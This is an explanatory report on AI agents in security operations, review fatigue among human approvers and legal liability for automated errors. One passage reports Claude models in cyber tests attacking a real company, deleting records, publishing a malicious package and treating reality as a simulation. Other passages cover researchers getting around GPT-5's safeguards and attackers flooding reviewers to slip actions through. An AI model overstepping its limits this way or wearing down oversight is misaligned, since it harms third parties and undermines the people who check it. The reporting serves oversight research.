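*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied a later version of the university's agent in daily use. Two researchers worked as analysts in the SOC for about 14 months and let experienced colleagues use the agent for the last four. The agent ran on small models inside the university's network and could search systems but not change them. In the study's data, six analysts used it on 108 tickets.

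The analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The agent generally rated activity as more suspicious than they did. In seven tickets, it labelled activity malicious that the analyst considered benign. Banstola and colleagues considered six of these judgement calls and one a clear error, in which the agent mistook a reference link in the ticket for evidence of malware on the machine.

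Local knowledge explained many of the smaller disagreements. The agent was uncertain about 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of encrypted tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew about this practice, but it wasn't recorded in any system the agent could search. A sentence about it in the agent's instructions might have settled all 15 tickets, but would also make an attacker who used such a tunnel more likely to escape notice.

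Across the 108 tickets, the agent never called something benign that the analyst called malicious. This is only mildly reassuring, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its evidence before deciding. If the agent overlooked a crucial log, the analysts may have overlooked it too, and nobody independently checked the verdicts.

The evidence on speed is somewhat better. In an earlier trial, Banstola and colleagues processed eight tickets both by hand and with the agent, and reported a time saving of about 40%. The saving calculated from their timings is 36%, but it varied with the order of processing. The agent saved 56% on tickets the researchers had already worked by hand, and only 4% on tickets they processed with the agent first. Whoever handles a ticket for the second time already knows what to look for, so the true saving probably lies between the two.

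In a larger experiment, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate alerts with or without an AI agent. Dropzone AI commissioned the study and makes the agent. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, people with the agent finished one scenario in 58 minutes with 97% accuracy, compared with 105 minutes and 68% for those without it. In the other scenario, the figures were 30 minutes and 85% with the agent, and 78 minutes and 63% without it.

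Random assignment makes this better evidence than most vendor figures, and the differences are large. But the experiment had many analysts and only two scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle the variety of alerts in a real queue. It also provides no rate of missed attacks.

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They expected that as they delegated more, their main worry would shift from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied too much on the models.

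### Responses that disrupt legitimate systems

False alarms do more harm once an agent can act on its own verdicts. If the agent in the example isolated the machine behind every alert it flagged, it would cut off about 200 healthy machines a day to stop 9.5 attacks.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the action costs. In the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst considered automated responses too risky, while another thought delay was worse: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". Both could be right about different actions. Let $p$ be the chance that the alert is real, $L$ the damage that acting immediately would prevent in a real attack, and $C$ the cost of acting wrongly. Acting without waiting for a person is worthwhile if:

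$$p \times L > (1-p) \times C$$

With $p$ at 4.5%, an immediate action is justified only if it would prevent damage of more than about 21 times the cost of a wrong action. If wrongly locking an account costs $100 in lost work, the lock must prevent more than about $2,100 of damage. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $50,000, the threshold is above $1 million. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is often wrong. If one faulty verdict locks every account at once, including those of the administrators who could undo it, the cost will be far more than $100 per account.

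In April 2025, Microsoft cancelled some of the tokens that keep users signed in, as a precaution after discovering that it had been logging them improperly. The cancellation mistakenly generated warnings that the users' credentials might have leaked. Some organisations had set Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, to block high-risk accounts automatically. Their rules worked as designed, but the false warnings caused them to lock out legitimate staff.

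A security tool can also do harm without misjudging an alert. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file describing new attack behaviour to look for. The file used 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have accessed. Because the software ran in the most privileged part of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

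CrowdStrike had tested this type of file before, but with settings that ignored the 21st field. It had also built its automated checker on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values, so the checker passed the faulty file. CrowdStrike then released the file to all customers at once, instead of in stages, without first trying it on a real machine. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them in person. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and later sued CrowdStrike.

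No AI agent was involved in the CrowdStrike outage, but an agent would need many of the same powers as CrowdStrike's software to respond to attacks quickly. Security software runs on nearly every machine, has unusually deep access and must act fast, so a mistake can reach every machine before anyone notices it.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. Its machine-learning system for detecting bots relied on a file that Cloudflare regenerated every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over a size limit and crashed the software that delivered web pages. Sites including X and ChatGPT returned errors for about three hours. On Cloudflare's older systems, the software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots automatically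 could also block real people.

Public examples of a language-model agent shutting down the wrong system in a company are harder to find. This may partly be because few teams let AI take more than low-risk actions, according to Kohgadai's survey. Companies also have little reason to publish such mistakes. Attackers might cause these shutdowns deliberately by faking signs of an attack on a critical server so that the automated defence takes it offline. In May 2026, the SANS Institute published a paper on this kind of manipulation, Marcio Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, which calls for limits on what automated containment can do to privileged systems.

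A response can also do too little. To remove an attacker, a team has to know everything the attacker changed, and agents often find only part of it. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) had 11 models investigate 25 incidents and answer several questions about each. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident correctly, but got every answer right in only eight incidents. GPT-5 got every answer right in five. It at first stopped some investigations as violations of its usage policy, and the researchers had to get around its safeguards.

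*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on planning the repair of ten compromised machines. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 72.4% on detection and planning combined. No model found and planned fixes for every problem on even one machine. Models tended to plan the obvious repair and leave other malicious changes in place, such as scheduled tasks that would let the attacker back in. Newer models may do better, but partial success is deceptive because a team that believes it has removed an attacker may stop looking.

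### Confirming that a target is in scope

An agent with the power to act must also act on the right system. In 2026, several AI models failed to ensure this during security tests that required them to break into a fictional target. Anthropic analysed four such incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

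During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable. The model almost never questioned this assumption, and went on to download user data in bulk and delete records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clear instructions about scope would probably have helped.

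They might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. In replays, it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but that is not always possible. In a separate UK government test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

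These models had instructions to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show how often a defensive agent would isolate the wrong machine. But defensive agents also infer their targets from names and addresses. The university's agent identified a computer from a temporary network address, which may belong to a different device an hour later. If such an agent could isolate machines and looked up the address for the wrong hour, it would cut off the wrong person's laptop and leave the infected one connected. A fixed list of machines that the agent may never isolate, enforced by separate software, would at least protect the most important servers from this mistake.

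## Why human approval weakens as volume grows

An organisation that uses AI for rule-governed work could still have a person approve every item before it takes effect. Suppose it handles 10,000 items a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 500 hours, the work of more than 62 people on eight-hour shifts without breaks. If the organisation has only five reviewers, the time available for each item is:

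$$\frac{5 \times 8 \times 3{,}600}{10{,}000} = 14.4 \text{ seconds}$$

The five reviewers could instead check 800 items properly and let the other 9,200 through unread. Most items go without a real check either way, but approving all 10,000 makes that harder to see because every item has an approval on record. Approving them all is nominal review, in which a person signs off without enough time or information to find an error. Fourteen seconds per item is still longer than the Cigna doctors or the Pressler & Pressler lawyer spent.

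Much of this work takes longer than three minutes, and inpatient coding and security investigations often take half an hour or more. AI can also make the shortage worse because it produces items faster than people did. If the volume doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, each item gets about seven seconds.

Hiring 58 more people would give everyone three minutes per item. Experiments suggest that many errors would still get through.

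### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) calls the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

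When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For moderately experienced radiologists it fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and for very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and they made 30% of the last 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have. The ratings also had no consequences for patients. The results are good evidence that radiologists can follow bad advice, but they don't show how often this happens in a hospital.

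People can also trust a machine too much when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. A security analyst could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that the alerts an agent closed were harmless.

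Language models can mislead trained people too. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For about half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. Mandatory training at Sullivan & Cromwell did not prevent the firm's errors either.

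Experience may protect reviewers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. False AI findings cut the share of "unremarkable" ratings by inexperienced readers from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. With only nine readers, the study is weak evidence that senior staff are immune to automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were not immune.

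AI can still improve people's work overall. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Following an AI that is usually right usually helps, but it becomes a problem when an organisation relies on the reviewer to check the AI independently.

Suppose software gets 500 of 10,000 items wrong. A manager who knows that reviewers catch 80% of errors when working alone might expect 100 to get through. But if seeing the software's answer lowers their catch rate to 20%, 400 get through, four times as many as the manager expected.

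### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In visual-search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

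This implies that a more accurate system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. They asked people online to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around any T it found. The AI was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group.

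Sometimes the AI drew a box around the wrong shape in an image with no T. People could spot the error just by looking inside the box, and with the less accurate systems they nearly always spotted it. With the 95% system they missed significantly more of these false alarms. However, each person in that group saw only two of them, and a follow-up experiment found a similar trend that was not statistically significant.

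The stronger result is that when the AI missed a target, people did worse than those working without AI. People without AI found about 74% of the targets, while people with AI found fewer than 70% of those it failed to mark, whatever the system's overall accuracy. They apparently searched less carefully when the AI drew no box or drew it in the wrong place.

A more accurate system is still better overall, as Matzen and colleagues also found. Wolfe's miss rates illustrate why, if they carry over to reviewing 10,000 items:

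| Items that are wrong | Errors | Share missed | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 4,650 | 350 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |

The better system lets through far fewer errors, but it still lets through 30, when a manager would expect seven from the old miss rate. Each error also takes much longer to find. At three minutes per item, reviewers spend about six minutes for each error they catch in the top row and about seven hours in the bottom one. A reviewer who goes most of a day without finding an error has little reason to keep reading closely, and managers have a strong incentive to ask for faster reviews.

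Errors may be much rarer than 1%. In the SOC example with 10,000 alerts a day, the agent wrongly closed about one alert in 20,000. By comparison, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women in screening mammography, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Early explanations held that people become biased towards answering "absent". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people mentally disengage from the task. If so, giving reviewers more time per item would help less than managers might hope. Most of this research concerns images, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to reading claims or briefs.

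### Fatigue from repeated approvals

The most direct evidence on approving AI agents' actions comes from programming, where many agents ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of such requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command.

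Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Requiring both the check and a person's approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

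Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either, since people who click quickly also get through more requests. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that these problems would have to be very large for approving every command to be an effective safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automatic check still misses 11%.

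Outside the test, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests users engage when they have a real choice.

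Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well for a programmer watching one agent, but a billing office that submits thousands of claims an hour has nobody in a position to interrupt.

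Switching off approvals can also cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

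In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline among people who review AI agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. They followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest.

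Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The fall in comments may reflect declining effort, as Yu and colleagues believe, or better code, which gives reviewers less to comment on. All four main agents received updates that year. The study did not measure code quality, so it can't distinguish habit from justified trust.

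### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely does the work may also become worse at judging it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, at four endoscopy centres in Poland. It covered 19 experienced doctors who had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

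The study did not assign doctors at random, and a change in the kinds of patients they saw could explain some of the drop. It also does not show whether any loss would last. In the University of Minnesota trial, by contrast, law students who used AI early did better later, even when working without it.

Billing offices and law firms could also gradually lose the people who can recognize a wrong answer if new staff only approve software's work. Their current reviewers learned to spot errors by coding charts and checking cases themselves. This is a plausible concern rather than a finding, because the Polish study did not cover training new staff.

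### A model in which each review tires the reviewer

If approvals use up attention, asking for more of them could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action by a coding agent a risk score, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and escalates the rest to a person. The person's reliability $r$, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, $\ell$:

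$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

$C$ is the reviewer's capacity. When $C = 25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge:

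| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simpler example shows why safety peaks below full escalation. Suppose 50 of 125 actions are dangerous, spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the guard escalates all 125, the reviewer's average reliability is about 48%, so the reviewer stops about 24 of the dangerous actions. If the guard escalates only 65, including 48 of the dangerous ones, average reliability rises to about 75% and the reviewer stops about 36.

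The guard must be good at picking which actions to escalate, though. If it chose 65 at random, only about 26 would be dangerous and the reviewer would stop about 19 of those, so escalating everything would be safer. Reviewer fatigue therefore justifies escalating less only if the guard can identify which actions are probably harmless.

The peak in Turan's model follows from an assumption about how reviewers tire, not from a study of people. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and does not recover during breaks, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session. An organisation should measure how its own reviewers' performance changes over a shift rather than adopt 64% or 72% as a target.

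The model also suggests that an attacker could use up the reviewer's attention by surrounding one malicious action with routine ones. With a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, it did not succeed until there were about 100. In a SOC, an attacker could do this by triggering harmless alerts on purpose.

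### Better information for the reviewer

Reviewers may fail because their screens show them too little information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an AI agent. In one kind of unsafe request, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send that instead. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

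Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

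More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of organising the same facts better is less certain. After adjustment, the better layout reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

The conditions also made the reviewers' task easier. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers did not have to search for rare cases, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. Even with the best screen, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 items would take about 92 hours, more than twice the time five reviewers have in a day.

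Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people in which explanations could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A medical coding tool that links each diagnosis code to a sentence in the patient's record might meet that condition for codes it adds. It would help much less with codes it omits, because those have no linked sentence to check.

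The same research supports asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, which reduces over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the task from scratch. If that takes three minutes per item, the five reviewers can do it for no more than 800 of the 10,000 items, so it suits selected important cases better than the whole queue.

Requiring a written reason takes less time. Sánchez cites a 2026 opinion article on professional ethics in which Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, with a reason other than that the system produced it. Sánchez adds that such records would make disagreements visible later, but does not test whether they improve decisions. A reviewer with 14 seconds per item would probably paste in a stock phrase.

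Organisations can also warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. But the physicians who followed bad advice had already had 20 hours of training, so a warning on a screen may have only a limited effect.

### Planted errors and workload limits

Because screeners rarely see real weapons, many countries require airports to use software that inserts fake ones into X-ray images of travellers' bags. The software tells screeners that a weapon was fake once they spot it. Screeners who miss too many fakes get more training.

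In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for letters that rarely appeared. In some blocks, the researchers added images containing a target and gave feedback after each one. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

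The benefit did not extend to other targets. When students had to look for both a T and an O but the planted images contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted more often. A law firm that planted only invented cases might therefore make its lawyers better at finding those without helping them notice a real case that does not support the argument.

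Planting errors also takes up reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted images to every 250 real ones in their first experiment. The same ratio would add 2,000 planted items to a queue of 10,000. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Managers can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting even a small number of them. If a billing office plants 100 wrong claims over a month and its coders catch 60, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also found 30 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, so about 20 got through. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and the office must remove every planted claim before it reaches an insurer.

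Other attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. In experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the tendency to miss them, and showing people the parts of an image they had not looked at made no difference. Requiring reviewers to spend at least a minute on each item could fail in the same way, since they can spend that minute thinking about something else.

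Managers can also limit how many items one person reviews in a shift. This is sensible because Anthropic's testers became less alert during their sessions. But even if every reviewer stayed as alert as those testers were at the start, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals from the same person, but they did not test either idea.

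## Who is liable for an automated error

People who approve AI output in bulk miss many of its errors, and legal responsibility for those errors seldom falls only on the company that made the software. The degree of knowledge or carelessness required for liability differs by field. A hospital that overbills Medicare is liable under the main federal fraud law only if it knew of the problem or disregarded the risk. A lawyer can face sanctions for unknowingly citing an invented case, because the lawyer should have checked it. A security company whose product crashes a customer's computers may owe very little under its contract unless it was grossly careless.

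### What a biller must have known

The False Claims Act covers false claims for almost any federal money, including Medicare payments, but not ordinary claims to private insurers. McGuireWoods stresses that not every wrong claim creates liability under the Act. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, must prove that the claim was false, that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay, and that the provider acted "knowingly".

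Congress defined "knowingly" in the False Claims Act to include three states of mind, none of which requires an intent to defraud. Suppose a hospital's coding software adds an anaemia code to charts that do not support it. A billing manager who has read the charts and submits the claims anyway has actual knowledge. A manager who has been warned about the code by coders and avoids opening any charts so as not to find out is in deliberate ignorance. A manager who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claims are false and submits them without resolving it acts with reckless disregard.

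In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whether a defendant knowingly submitted false claims depends on what it believed when it submitted them. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. Whistleblowers alleged that SuperValu reported its higher list prices while selling the same drugs to many customers at a discount. The lower courts had ruled for the company because a reasonable person could have read the phrase as allowing this, whatever its executives thought. After the Supreme Court's decision, a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that they had not cost the government anything, so the company won.

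The ruling matters for billing software because coding rules are often ambiguous. An office that honestly believes a past condition belongs on the claim has a good defence even if an auditor later disagrees, but an office that suspects the code is wrong can't defend itself with a plausible reading that a lawyer finds afterwards. The court did not decide whether a company is also reckless when it fails to notice a risk so obvious that it should have. That question could decide a case against a hospital that switched on coding software and never checked the results.

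Whether a mistake becomes a false claim therefore depends largely on whether the organization was warned about it. UCHealth's alleged failure to act on complaints about its vital-signs rule is the kind of evidence the government looks for. AI billing systems can produce more of this evidence because they often record confidence scores, overrides and exceptions. McGuireWoods notes that staff can change confidence thresholds, suppress flags or bypass the exception queue to get more claims out, and the system may record that too.

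According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026), AI does not change the knowledge standard, but a provider that uses it without adequate testing or monitoring risks being accused of recklessness. In February 2026 the health department's inspector general listed AI-generated prompts that ask doctors about diagnoses as potentially abusive in Medicare Advantage. Snell & Wilmer takes the guidance to suggest that regulators will not accept a perfunctory sign-off on those prompts. This is a law firm's prediction, not a ruling, but it seems right because a doctor who clicks "agree" on every prompt adds no evidence that the patient had the condition.

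### The duty to repay

Federal law requires a provider that identifies a Medicare overpayment to report and return it within 60 days. Keeping the money past the deadline can violate the False Claims Act, even if the original claim was an honest mistake. The duty covers overpayments received within the past six years.

Since January 2025, Medicare's rules have used the False Claims Act's definition of knowledge to decide when a provider has "identified" an overpayment. A provider that has found one can suspend the repayment deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether there are related overpayments. The extra time is useful when an error is systematic. If an auditor traces one patient's unsupported anaemia code to the software, the hospital has reason to suspect every other claim the same fault could have affected. Refunding only the first claim would leave the hospital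 at risk of liability for the rest.

### What 1,000 small errors could cost

A provider that loses a False Claims Act case owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The federal regulation *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015* (eCFR, 2026) sets that penalty between $14,308 and $28,619. The government normally raises the range each year for inflation, but it did not for 2026 because a government shutdown had left it without the price data, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

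Suppose software causes 1,000 knowingly false claims, each overpaid by $200. The government loses $200,000, and the minimum award is:

$$3 \times \$200{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times \$14{,}308 = \$14{,}908{,}000$$

The maximum total is about $29.2 million. If the same $200,000 came from ten claims overpaid by $20,000 each, the minimum would be only $743,080. Penalties are largest relative to the overpayment when there are many small errors, the kind billing software is most likely to produce.

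Courts sometimes impose such awards. A Florida cancer clinic, Pinellas Hematology & Oncology, had to pay about $1.18 million over 214 false claims that cost Medicare $755.54. A federal appeals court upheld the award in 2021, rejecting an argument that it violated the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In 2024 another appeals court accepted the same argument and threw out an award of several million dollars against an Iowa sleep doctor. So the formula gives the statutory minimum, but the Constitution may limit what a court can award.

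Most cases settle, usually for far less. UCHealth's $23 million settlement was twice the $11.5 million in restitution, and a multiple of about two is common. At twice restitution, the hospital in the example would pay $400,000 instead of $14.9 million.

Both sides have reasons to accept this. The government may need to review many medical charts to prove that the claims were false, and could still fail to prove knowledge. A hospital that fights and loses risks exclusion from federal health programmes, which few hospitals could survive. The government has little interest in bankrupting a hospital that its Medicare patients need, and it gives credit for cooperation. The Act lets a court reduce triple damages to double for a provider that reports its violation within 30 days and cooperates fully.

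### Lawyers answer for what they should have checked

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer who signs or files a document in a federal civil case certifies that existing law supports its arguments, or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", a requirement that the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted in a 2026 case about AI errors in a patent brief. Honestly believing that a case exists does not meet this standard if the lawyer never looked it up.

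In July 2026, a federal court in Tacoma sanctioned a lawyer whose filings contained dozens of inaccurate citations that appeared to come from AI. Two expert reports the lawyer submitted had similar errors. The Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court* (2026) concludes that not understanding the technology is no excuse. By contrast, a hospital that did not know its software invented information would at least have an argument against liability under the False Claims Act.

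The consequences are smaller, though. A Rule 11 sanction is limited to what is needed to deter the conduct, so fines are usually a few thousand dollars. Some appeals courts also require something close to bad faith for a sanction when the judge raises the problem without a motion from the opponent, as often happens with invented cases. The law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

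Professional conduct rules add duties to supervise. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers and non-lawyer assistants follow the rules. The association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, firms should set clear policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the association's lead.

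Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. Reviewing a sample can be enough. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller subset against the originals and found them accurate. But the opinion also calls for lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. This makes sense because one invented case in an unchecked brief is enough to bring sanctions.

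English courts rely on similar duties. In *Ayinde* (2025), a senior panel of the High Court warned that lawyers who cite invented authorities may be referred to their regulator or, in the worst cases, face contempt proceedings. It also called on the heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to prevent this, and said courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

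### Drafting and local counsel in 2026

Responsibility for supervision is hardest to assign when a lawyer from another state drafts a filing and a local lawyer signs it. The Mississippi judge in the Withers case fined both kinds of lawyer and removed them all, but other courts in 2026 distinguished more sharply between the two.

In January, Judge Mark Kearney in Philadelphia punished two lawyers over a motion that contained eight invented citations. The citations came from what the filing lawyer called one of the most premier legal research tools. Kearney noted in *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc* (2026) that local lawyers swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules. The filing lawyer had to pay $4,000, and both lawyers had to circulate the ruling (Mealey's, *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites*, 2026). The other lawyer also had to share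 his firm's new AI policy with a Philadelphia lawyers' group (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

In February, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas was stricter in a patent case between Lexos Media and Overstock. It found that all five of Lexos's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented legal authority, but it released one of them from further sanctions. Two of the others had not read the filings, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. The local lawyer, David Cooper, had read them but had not checked the citations, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case. The court counted that earlier warning against him, even though a Rule 11 violation does not depend on what the lawyer knew.

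The most lenient treatment of local counsel came from a federal magistrate judge in Delaware, who found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but none on local counsel, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

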